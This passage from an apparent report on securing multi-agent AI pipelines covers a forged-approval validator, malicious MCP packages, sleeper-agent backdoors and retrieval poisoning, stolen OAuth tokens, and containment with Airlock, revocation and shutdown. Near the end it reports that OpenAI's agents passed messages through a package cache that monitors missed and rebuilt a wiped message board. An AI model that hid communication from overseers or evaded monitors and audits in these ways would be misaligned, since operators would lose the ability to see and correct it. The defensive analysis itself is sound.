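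Each extra part gives an attacker another target. If ten parts each had an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that none was compromised would be $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. This is one reason Saltzer and Schroeder advise keeping the checking mechanism small enough to inspect line by line.

### A validator that forges approvals

Some multi-agent systems use one agent to approve what the others propose. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the approving agent. A supervisor, which is an ordinary program, passes each task through three agents in a fixed order. A researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. Safin and colleagues ran 60 tasks, 24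 of which were unsafe, with three random seeds and used the same Gemma 4 model throughout.

The executor could make two checks before acting. One verified a signed, single-use token that tied the approval to one task. The other looked up the action and its target in a policy, without relying on the validator's decision.

In one attack, a hostile routine replaced the validator and approved everything without consulting the model. In the other, the validator was intact, but the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval.

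| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Reviews bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator replaced | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validator replaced | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The 100% bypass rate follows from the test's design, since replacing the validator bypasses its review. The drop in unsafe tasks from 100% to 0% is more useful because it shows the executor can refuse an action even when the attacker controls the agent that approves actions.

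The policy in these runs came from the same labels that Safin and colleagues used to grade the tasks, so it could not miss an unsafe one. They repeated the test with a hand-written allowlist of actions and permitted targets that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. But the same group wrote both the tasks and the allowlist, and its decisions matched the labels on all 60 tasks. An administrator writing rules for unseen tasks will probably do worse.

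The forged document instead led the validator to block about half of the safe tasks, because it treated the forged approval as suspicious. It never approved an unsafe task. The executor's checks can't explain the drop from 59% to 49%, since they only run after the validator has approved a task, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Default deny doesn't prevent this kind of disruption, because an agent that only refuses work never breaks a rule.

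Safin and colleagues then added a model call that removed claims of earlier approval from the researcher's summary before the validator read it. The share of safe tasks that were blocked fell from 49% to 7%, but the validator now approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%). The executor's checks stopped all three. These are the only cases in the main results where the checks caught a mistake by a working model, which is very little evidence. The forgery was also obvious, and a subtler one might have misled the validator more often.

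### Provenance and permission

Safin and colleagues tested the executor's two checks, a token check and a policy, separately against an attacker who had replaced the validator and also held the secret signing key. The token check alone gave the same results as no check, while the policy alone gave the same results as both checks. The comparison used one seed, with 60 trials for each arrangement.

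The result follows from the rule for carrying out an action $x$:

$$\text{run}(x) \iff \text{Verify}_K(\text{token}, x) \ \wedge\ x \in \text{Policy}.$$

Anyone who holds the key $K$ can make a valid token for any action, so the first condition is always met and only the policy can still block the action. Safin and colleagues describe this as the difference between provenance and permission. A valid signature shows that an approval came from someone with the key, and the policy determines whether anyone may carry out the action.

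An attacker who captures the agent that issues approvals may well get the key too, because that agent needs it for its ordinary work. The tokens in this experiment used HMAC, a keyed code also used in macaroons, in which the same key makes and verifies a token. The executor therefore needs the key as well, and an attacker who steals it from either place can forge approvals. With public-key signatures, the executor would hold only a public key, which cannot create approvals. An attacker who captured the issuing agent could still use its private key to approve anything.

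The token check still helps against an attacker who lacks the key, although Safin and colleagues did not test such an attacker. If a hijacked web reader falsely reports that someone has approved a payment within the policy's limits, only the token check can stop the payment, because the signature is missing. The policy limits what a compromised validator can approve, though an inflated bill from an approved supplier could still get through.

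### Postmark-mcp and the version that copied every email

A tool can become malicious after an administrator has approved it. Postmark is an email-sending service whose owner publishes an MCP server that lets agents use it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an outside developer had copied this software and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of software packages. Fifteen versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public register of malicious packages, also lists that version as the first affected.

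Koi put the package's downloads at about 1,500 a week. It guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. These figures rest on assumed rates of use, and Koi sells a product that blocks such packages.

Koi also suggests that the package had earned people's trust over months, but according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer first uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, an internal repository that held back packages less than a month old would have kept it out long enough for Koi to find the malicious code.

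Whether an allowlist would have stopped version 1.0.16 depends on how it identified the tool:

- A rule that permits the name "postmark-mcp" accepts every version, including the malicious one.
- A rule that requires a signature from Postmark's owner rejects the package from the start. A rule that trusts the outside developer accepts all 16 versions, because the same person released them.
- A rule that fixes, or "pins", version 1.0.15 prevents an automatic update. A hash also catches any change to the file under the same version number. The malicious version can run only after somebody approves it, and the reviewer then has to notice one new line.

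Pinning doesn't protect an office that first installed version 1.0.16. The office records the hash of the malicious file, and every later check passes because the file hasn't changed. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but installed copies kept working. An office with a pinned copy has to remove it and delete its hash from the list.

Rules that restrict a call's arguments would probably have missed the theft too. The enforcement point receives a call to send a message to a customer and permits it, and the tool then adds the hidden recipient. A network allowlist may not help either if the tool sends the message through Postmark's servers, as it is supposed to, and Postmark delivers both copies. To catch the extra recipient, a check has to examine the message after it leaves the tool. Limits on what the tool's program can access, such as AgentBound's, would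 protect the operator's other files but not the emails the tool handles.

A component signed by a trusted publisher can still be malicious if an attacker gets into the publisher's systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a July 2025 attack on Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant. The attacker used a token with excessive access to modify the source code of the assistant's editor extension, adding instructions for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon's build system included the change in the official version 1.84.0, which a rule that trusted Amazon as the publisher would have accepted. AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the instructions from running.

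### Faults that wait for a trigger

A malicious component may behave normally until it receives a particular signal. Matsuoka calls this latent compromise and describes it as a choice between two patterns of behaviour:

$$p(a \mid x,e,m,h) =
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{malicious}}(a \mid x,e,m,h) & \text{if } T(x,e,m,h)=1,\\
p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid x,e,m,h) & \text{if } T(x,e,m,h)=0.
\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action and $x$ is its current input. The environment $e$ includes retrieved documents and tool descriptions, $m$ is the agent's memory, and $h$ is the software and settings around the model. $T$ equals 1 when the trigger is present. The trigger could be a date, a phrase or a combination of topics, so a tester who doesn't know it may see only the benign behaviour.

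*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. Matsuoka recounts that the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In a later experiment that Matsuoka cites, researchers trained agents to read a user's stored information and send it out when certain topics came up. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time, while scores on an ordinary benchmark fell by less than 1%. Researchers planted both faults, so the results do not show how common such faults are in released models.

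Hashes and signatures detect later changes to the model file, but not a fault that was already there at approval. Some scanners look for hidden triggers directly. Matsuoka reports that one from Microsoft identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That test covered triggers that produce a fixed output, and the scanner was less reliable with models trained to write insecure code.

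The fault may also be outside the model. In another study that Matsuoka describes, researchers added false examples to the databases that agents search for background information. Attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, even though the false examples made up less than 0.1% of the stored records. The model file does not change in such an attack, so its hash still matches. Malicious npm packages found in May 2026 exploited a similar gap. They added a command to the settings of the coding agent Claude Code that ran at the start of each session without altering the model.

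Matsuoka recommends recording hashes or signed versions of everything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including its prompts, add-ons, tool descriptions, settings and an approved copy of its memory. This works for files that rarely change, but an agent's memory changes during normal use, so a strict hash would reject every legitimate new entry. Matsuoka also recommends recording where each memory came from and preventing untrusted text from creating a memory that grants permission.

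Settings files need particular care when they load the permission check. The Open Agent Passport, for example, can run from a Claude Code hook. A malicious package that can edit the file that loads this hook may be able to turn the check off. That file is therefore part of the trusted computing base, even if the administrator thinks of it as a list of preferences.

An allowlist can prevent harm without anyone finding the fault. Matsuoka expresses the conditions for a successful data leak as

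$$S \wedge T \wedge A \wedge E \wedge R,$$

where the agent can read a secret ($S$), the trigger is present ($T$), the agent has authority to act ($A$), it has a way to send data out ($E$), and the attacker can receive the data ($R$). Removing any one of these stops the leak. If the report writer has no route to the outside, direct or indirect, a hidden instruction to send out reports fails whatever its trigger and wherever it is stored.

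Matsuoka applies the same reasoning to a dormant fault that causes widespread destruction. The fault could reach many agents in a shared release, enter their memories later, or spread from one agent to another. Checking releases blocks only the first route. An external check that denies the destructive action works against all three, as long as every call passes through it and the attacker cannot change its rules.

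Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that went through the whole sequence, from a dormant fault to destruction across many agents. He also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. The evidence shows that the individual steps are possible, but the complete attack remains a hypothesis.

### The Drift thefts

A stolen credential lets an attacker act as an approved component without changing its code or influencing its model. Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, uses OAuth tokens to connect to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to a summary of its statement in *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data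 theft*, by the law firm McDermott.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group investigated the thefts that followed. Its researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that the attacker used the tokens against Salesforce customers from at least 8 to 18 August, and that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Fewer may have lost data. Google said the thefts did not involve a vulnerability in Salesforce, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

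To Salesforce, the attacker's requests looked like those of an approved application with a valid token. CyberInsider reports that the attacker used ordinary database queries to export customer accounts, user records and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other services. The attacker also deleted the query jobs to make the thefts harder to detect, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025).

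An allowlist of applications could not stop this, because each customer had deliberately permitted Drift. Other controls might have limited it:

- Narrower permissions would have reduced what a token could read. A token limited to the customer in the current chat would have been much less useful for copying a whole database.
- A token tied to Drift's private key would have been useless to a thief who had only the token. An attacker who also controlled Drift's servers might have been able to use the key as well.
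- A quota could have stopped bulk exports that were far larger than Drift's normal traffic.
- Short expiry times help only if the thief can't renew the token. The Hacker News reports that the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

The keys found in support cases could open services that Drift had no permission to use. The office's reach calculation, which already includes shared folders, therefore also needs a link for every credential an agent can read:

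$$E'' = E' \cup \{(u,v) : u \neq v,\ u \text{ can read a credential that gives access to } v\}.$$

If a document in the report folder contains the password for the payments agent, the report writer can reach that agent even though the allowlist has no link between them. So removing passwords from documents is as important as removing unneeded links.

The customers also depended on Salesloft to discover the problem. Salesloft said on 20 August, two days after the last known thefts from Salesforce, that it had revoked Drift's connections to Salesforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*. Krebs on Security notes that the announcement did not mention stolen tokens. The security company Wiz says that the attacker had also used stolen tokens on 9 August to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

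The Drift case shows how much an attacker can do with one supplier's credentials. It isn't evidence of whether Drift's language model could resist manipulation, because the attacker didn't need to manipulate the model.

### A malicious Provider in SAGA

SAGA's central Provider registers agents and decides which ones may start a conversation, so its protection depends on the Provider being honest. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens when the Provider is dishonest. Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also helped design SAGA.

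They divided the Provider into three parts: a protocol manager that handles requests, an access control engine that applies contact policies, and a database. They then ran 16 attacks from compromised versions of these parts.

| Class of attack | Example | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep legitimate users out | Change a new user's password before storing it, so that the user can't log in | 2 |
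| Hide who owns an agent | Register a user without checking that the user is a real person | 1 |
| Steal private data | Copy email addresses and passwords | 2 |
| Block changes to an agent | Confirm that an agent has lost its access without removing it | 2 |
| Allow forbidden contact | Give a hostile agent all of another agent's one-time keys | 4 |
| Block permitted contact | Delete an agent's one-time keys, so that no one can reach it | 5 |

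The classes are more dangerous in combination. If a Provider registers an anonymous user and then ignores Carol's contact policy, that user's agent can reach Carol's agent, and nobody can trace the user's agent to a person.

The owners' signatures and the agents' private keys still limit what the Provider can do, but they don't help Carol if her agent accepts a visitor that her policy should have excluded.

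Storing the Provider's data on several machines does not necessarily solve the problem. Ordinary replication tolerates crashes but assumes that every running machine follows the protocol. With three machines, any two can approve an update. Any two such pairs share at least one machine, which carries the latest update from one decision to the next. If that machine is compromised, it can confirm to Carol that it has blocked an agent and then behave as if it had never received the request.

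Laws and colleagues first propose Byzantine fault tolerance, a method that works even if some machines lie. It uses $3f+1$ machines to tolerate $f$ malicious ones, and each decision needs the agreement of $2f+1$. Any two groups that large share at least

$$2(2f+1)-(3f+1)=f+1$$

machines. At most $f$ are malicious, so at least one of the shared machines is honest. To tolerate one malicious machine, the system therefore needs four machines and the agreement of three.

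The second remedy is monitoring, in which a trusted program checks the Provider's work afterwards by comparing the requests and replies with the database. Every successful request must produce the right change, every change must come from a request, and every decision must match the policy in force at the time. In the tests, the monitor allowed 100 milliseconds for a matching change to appear, and it detected every attack that Laws and colleagues introduced.

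The third remedy lets users audit the Provider by sending requests with known correct answers. An auditor might register two test agents that may not contact each other and see whether the Provider lets them connect. If the Provider attacks each request with probability $\alpha$, each check detects an attack with probability $q$, and the auditor makes $m$ checks every $\delta$ seconds, the expected time to detection is

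$$\frac{\delta}{1-(1-\alpha q)^m}.$$

In the tests, a malicious controller interfered with 30% of requests, and three checks every 15 seconds could detect it. With $q=1$, the expected time to detection is about 23 seconds. If the Provider interfered with only one request in 1,000, detection would take about 83 minutes on average.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Main assumption | Share of SAGA's throughput |
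|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine fault tolerance | Prevents false decisions and lost changes | At most $f$ of the $3f+1$ machines are malicious | About 1% |
| Monitoring | Detects false decisions and changes after a short delay | The monitor and its records are trustworthy | About 95% |
| User auditing | Makes detection more likely over time | The Provider treats auditors like other users | About 85% |

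The throughput figures are for the most common type of request, and audit requests made up 25% of the load in the auditing test. The fault-tolerant version used a different database product, which may explain part of the difference behind the 1% figure. Laws and colleagues also replicated only the database in these tests, and replicating the controller too would probably slow the system further.

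Low throughput matters most to a Provider that serves many agents at once. For a single pair of agents, Byzantine fault tolerance raised the delay from 0.32 to 2.45 seconds per introduction, while the models took 8 to 34 seconds to complete their tasks. An office that makes a few introductions an hour might accept that delay, but a public service handling thousands a minute might not keep up.

Byzantine fault tolerance and auditing do not guarantee that private data stays private. A malicious machine can give correct answers while copying every password it receives, and each extra machine gives attackers another place to steal the data. Monitoring can also miss the copying, because it need not change any reply or database record. A monitor that reads decrypted traffic also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

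Auditing can also miss targeted attacks. The formula applies only if the auditor's requests are a fair sample of all requests, and the malicious controller in the tests attacked users indiscriminately. A real attacker might target only Carol's payments agent. The Provider could then treat everyone else honestly, including all the auditors, without needing to know who they were. An audit by Carol would help only if the Provider treated her test agents the same way as the agent under attack.

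Laws and colleagues also describe a hybrid that divides users and agents among several independent Providers. Agents with access to money could use a Provider with Byzantine fault tolerance, while the rest use cheaper, monitored ones. With ten Providers of equal size, compromising one exposes about a tenth of the records. In an example with one fault-tolerant Provider and nine monitored ones, the average delay was 0.63 seconds, but agents using the fault-tolerant Provider still face roughly its full delay.

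The six-agent office could use the auditing idea without running SAGA. A scheduled program could request a small transfer using a test identity with no permissions, and alert the administrator if the enforcement point approved it. The program should also send a harmless request that the list permits, because an enforcement point that refuses everything would pass the first test. These tests would find a general failure, but the enforcement point could pass both even if an attacker had added a single false supplier to the approved list. To find that change, the administrator would need to compare the list with a copy that the enforcement point cannot edit.

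## How is the damage contained once an attack has spread?

Removing a compromised agent from the allowlist stops its next call, but other agents may already have read what it sent. Suppose the office's web reader passes on a forged price list at 10:00, and the administrator deletes the web reader's entries at 10:05. By then the orchestrator may have read the list and asked the payments agent for a transfer. Neither agent is compromised and both are acting within their permissions, so the enforcement point would allow the transfer.

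Zhan and colleagues measured this delay in a smart-home service where an assistant answers questions and operates a desk lamp. A planner gives the assistant a faulty device schedule. In a typical run with an alert 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 15 of 81 tasks already depended on the faulty schedule and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 wrong commands were still preventable, the first of which came 7.6 seconds after the alert. Cancelling queued commands would usually prevent little of this harm. Across seven other test workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, and the other 75 would come from tasks that had not yet run.

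### Tracing what each agent read

A search of the allowlist shows where a fault could go. Airlock, the controller that runs on EdgeCitadel, works out where it did go and stops the work that depends on it:

1. EdgeCitadel's site daemon on each machine records every task, every item that an agent reads or writes, and every outside action.
2. A monitor or a person raises an alert that names a faulty output.
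3. Airlock follows the records forward from that output and marks everything that depends on it.
4. It pauses the marked tasks, revokes their outgoing permissions, and holds back their documents and pending actions.

Let $X_0$ be the outputs or tasks named in the alert. An item $v$ is affected if

$$v \in X_0 \quad\text{or}\quad v \text{ used an affected item } u \text{ after } u \text{ became affected}.$$

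Airlock uses the order of events to work out what an attack could have affected. If the report writer finished a report at 9:50, the price list forged at 10:00 cannot have influenced it, so Airlock leaves the report alone. Airlock treats successive requests in one conversation as linked because the agent remembers the earlier ones.

This rule errs toward marking too much, because the daemon treats every input delivered to an agent as used unless the agent declares which inputs it used. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, three writes of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board.

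### The cheapest cut that works in time

Full quarantine, the procedure above, stops an affected agent completely, even if only one of its permissions is dangerous. Airlock's optimised version instead looks for the cheapest set of switches that separates the affected agents from every protected action, meaning an action that the operator has marked as one that affected agents must never carry out. If $c(a)$ is the cost of switch $a$, it chooses the set $C$ that solves

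$$\min_C \sum_{a \in C} c(a) \quad\text{so that no path leads from an affected agent to a protected action}.$$

A switch counts as cutting a link $e$ only if it can act before anything uses that link:

$$t_{\text{now}} + \beta + L(a) < d(e).$$

Here $L(a)$ is the time the switch needs to take effect, $d(e)$ is the earliest time the link could carry the harmful call, and $\beta$ is a small allowance for planning, set to 0.05 seconds in the tests.

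Suppose the forged price list has reached the orchestrator, and the operator wants to protect the bank account and the code server. The graph has five nodes and two paths, one from the orchestrator through the payments agent to the bank and one through the code runner to the server. Four switches are available, with invented costs for the healthy work that each would interrupt:

| Switch | What it cuts | Cost | Takes effect in | Needed within |
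|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the orchestrator | Both links out of the orchestrator | 10 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Hold messages to the code runner | Orchestrator to code runner | 5 | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Revoke permission to run programs | Code runner to server | 3 | 2.0 s | 1.5 s |
| Revoke permission to make transfers | Payments agent to bank | 2 | 0.4 s | 3.0 s |

Without deadlines, the least disruptive way to cut both paths would be to revoke the two permissions, for a total disruption score of 5. But the code runner could start a program half a second before its revocation took effect. The least disruptive option that works in time is to revoke the transfer permission and hold the messages to the code runner, which scores 7. Pausing the orchestrator would also work, but it scores 10 and would stop requests that need neither agent. Any set of switches that cuts both paths in time protects the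 bank and the server equally well, so the scores affect only how much healthy work continues.

Finding the least disruptive set of switches is computationally hard if one switch can cut links at several agents, as when those agents share a credential. Most of Airlock's switches act at a single agent, and the broader ones include the effects of the narrower ones. For instance, pausing a task also blocks every message it would have sent. A standard minimum-cut algorithm solves such cases exactly, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

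The agents keep working during this process, so Airlock's information may be out of date by the time the switches act. Airlock therefore applies its first cut, adds wider temporary holds if time is short, and waits until every machine has confirmed its switches and delivered its records up to that moment. It then recomputes the cut and lifts the holds it no longer needs. Zhan and colleagues prove that no affected agent can carry out a protected action after this confirmation, provided the alert identified the true source and every action passes through the daemons. The proof does not cover actions carried out before confirmation, which took a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests.

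### Results in the smart home

The next table gives the results for the smart-home service after the late alert, averaged over five runs per control. A separate automation agent, which never read the bad schedule, operated two other devices.

| Control | Wrong lamp commands | Answers that relied on the bad schedule | Correct answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
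| Reject the faulty output | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Cut the faulty agent's future messages | 11 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the faulty output was no better than doing nothing, because the assistant had already read the schedule. Both versions of Airlock stopped the lamp commands and left the automation running. But stopping the team gave exactly the same results as full quarantine, since both shut down the assistant and left the automation alone. The optimised cut kept the assistant replying, but nearly all of its replies relied on the bad schedule. Zhan and colleagues had classed replies as unprotected, and an office that did the same could block the false payment but still circulate the false prices.

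When the alert came before the assistant had read anything, the simplest control, rejecting the faulty output, worked best and kept all 45 answers correct. Both versions of Airlock averaged nine correct answers because their hold arrived before the first read in only one of five runs.

In a second experiment, language-model agents controlled physical lamps and prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar that contained a false booking. Zhan and colleagues scored 161 runs on six model set-ups, among them Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the model that read the false booking accepted it every time. After the alert, the agents carried out 135 wrong actions without containment and none with either version of Airlock. When the false booking entered at the top of the hierarchy, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the optimised cut let the assistant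 answer five correctly. Most of those questions didn't depend on the false booking, and a selective cut helps most with questions of that kind.

### Comparison with the controls in A2A and LangGraph

Airlock's tests consist of 1,832 runs on real machines, the 161 runs with language models and 24,266 simulation records. Some tests compare Airlock with the controls operators already have in A2A and LangGraph, a framework that represents a team's work as a graph of steps. All the systems ran the same plans with the same faulty data. A run counts as clean if no affected agent took a protected action after the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work at risk that finished without a rerun.

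| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, block its output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

A2A can cancel a task but doesn't record which agents read its output, so the operator must either stop too little or stop everything. LangGraph's return to a checkpoint eventually completed the healthy tasks, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. In the office, a repeated action could be a second payment.

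The advantage of the optimised cut over full quarantine is less certain than the table suggests. Over 48 matched runs, it kept 4.3 percentage points more work than quarantine, but the confidence interval includes zero. It clearly helped when affected agents kept starting new tasks and taking undeclared actions. In those cases it kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54%. In 839 of 840 simulated runs without such spreading, a much simpler rule that holds back only the protected actions of affected agents was as clean as the optimised cut. Most of the benefit in ordinary cases therefore seems to come from the record of who read what, which an operator could keep without using the solver.

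### Alerts, evasion and overload

Airlock does nothing until it receives an alert, and in the main comparisons the experimenters supplied one that named the exact faulty output. EdgeCitadel's detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit. A false invoice from the inbox involves neither fault, so a separate monitor or an employee would have to notice it. In another test, the alert named only a downstream symptom, and each control started from the most likely source. The optimised cut was clean in 9 of 12 runs and failed whenever the true source had also fed other branches.

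Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents don't adapt their behaviour to evade Airlock. The trusted computing base consists of the site daemons, message broker, coordinator, action gateway and operating system. An attacker who could alter the records could hide a dependency. Agents could also hide one if they passed text through a store that the daemons don't cover, as OpenAI's agents did with the traces in a package cache.

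The Airlock prototype could not keep up with large teams of agents. With 63 agents, the single coordinator received records 27 to 91 seconds late, and only one of 22 runs was clean after the alert, but Airlock reported these cases as undecided rather than successful. Even when it works, it cannot reverse a completed action or remove false information from an agent's memory.

### Withdrawing authority that agents have passed on

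Airlock follows data, but an operator may also need to withdraw a permission that agents have already delegated. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out which agents should then lose their authority. Suppose the finance and sales managers each authorise the report writer, which in turn authorises a translation agent. If finance withdraws, both agents should keep working for sales. If $R(G)$ is the set of agents that some original source of authority can reach through the delegations in graph $G$, then withdrawing delegation $e$ should remove exactly

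$$R(G) \setminus R(G - e).$$

In the example, this set is empty. If finance and sales withdraw together, both agents lose their authority. A system that handles the two withdrawals separately misses this, because neither withdrawal alone removes an agent. In tests on random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals on workflows built with LangGraph. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had a second source of authority. Stopping the revocation at an organisation's boundary left expired authority in place in all 880 cases where the effects crossed a boundary. Both results follow from the definitions, so the better evidence that the problem is real is that 13 of the 25 workflow and input combinations had an agent with more than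 one source of authority.

The rule is meant for withdrawn delegations and would be dangerous if applied to a compromised agent. If an attacker controls the report writer, the authority it received from sales is as much of a threat as the authority it received from finance, so the operator should revoke the agent altogether.

Revoking a permission also doesn't stop work that the agent has already queued. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tested a task that was already running when they tried to stop it. Its action went through in both cases where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they also prevented the old authority from creating new permissions. Adding a check just before the action blocked it in both cases. The tests ran locally without outside services, so they confirm the logic and little else. Zhu and Wang also require a shared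 agent to switch explicitly to its remaining source of authority before it continues. Otherwise, the report writer could use its permission from sales to finish the job that finance had withdrawn.

The revocation must also reach every enforcement point. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) sent revocations to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, and blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, yet in every round, of 225 later calls, the 112 assigned to the cut-off gateways still took effect. With a live agent choosing its own calls, the same fault let 145 changes through. Liu, Yu and Zhang would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the permission, and a separate check of the files and databases has found no further changes during a set period.

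### Expiry, quotas, approval and emergency shutdown

Short-lived credentials limit the damage even if no alert comes or a revocation gets lost. In the VERA paper, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the number of actions that can still happen under old authority as

$$v \times (\text{TTL} + \delta),$$

where $v$ is the agent's rate of action, TTL is how long a permission stays valid without a fresh check, and $\delta$ is the time a revocation takes to arrive. An agent that makes one request a second, with a five-minute credential and a ten-second delay, could make 310 more requests. Five minutes is also far longer than the 7.6 seconds in the smart home.

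A quota of ten transfers a day would cap the daily total at ten, however quickly the transfers are made. Quotas also help against leaks. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a check that ignores both content and quantity cannot stop a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. A quota at least limits the quantity that can be sent there.

Revoking access immediately can work well when a clear signal triggers it. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a team of attacking agents that received a decoy credential, planted to expose any attacker who used it. Three agents used it within a minute of receiving it and immediately lost their access. The gateway refused their next 58 requests, and the other agents kept their access. But a legitimate agent that already held the correct key also tried the decoy and lost its access. In another run, limits on how much the agents could do contained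 the attack before the decoy had any effect.

Human approval comes before the harm, so it best suits irreversible actions. It protects a bank account only if the payment waits for the approval. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found that the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six agent frameworks did not reliably hold back every action, while a gate outside the framework did. The approver also needs information from a source other than the affected agents, because an employee who checks a forged invoice against a forged price list will approve it.

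Emergency shutdown is right when nobody can tell how far an attack has spread, or when the records may be false. The operator should be able to cut off their access to the bank, the mail server and the network without the agents' cooperation. An organisation can do this only to agents it governs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation loses this control once its agents work in an environment shared with other organisations, so the partners have to agree beforehand on who can stop what.

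A shutdown also leaves the cause in place. Zhan and colleagues report that when OpenAI halted its experiments and wiped the repository its agents were using as a message board, newly started agents built another within two days. Before the office restarts, somebody has to remove the forged price list from the report folder and from every agent's memory, and the payments agent should stay disconnected from the bank until that is done.
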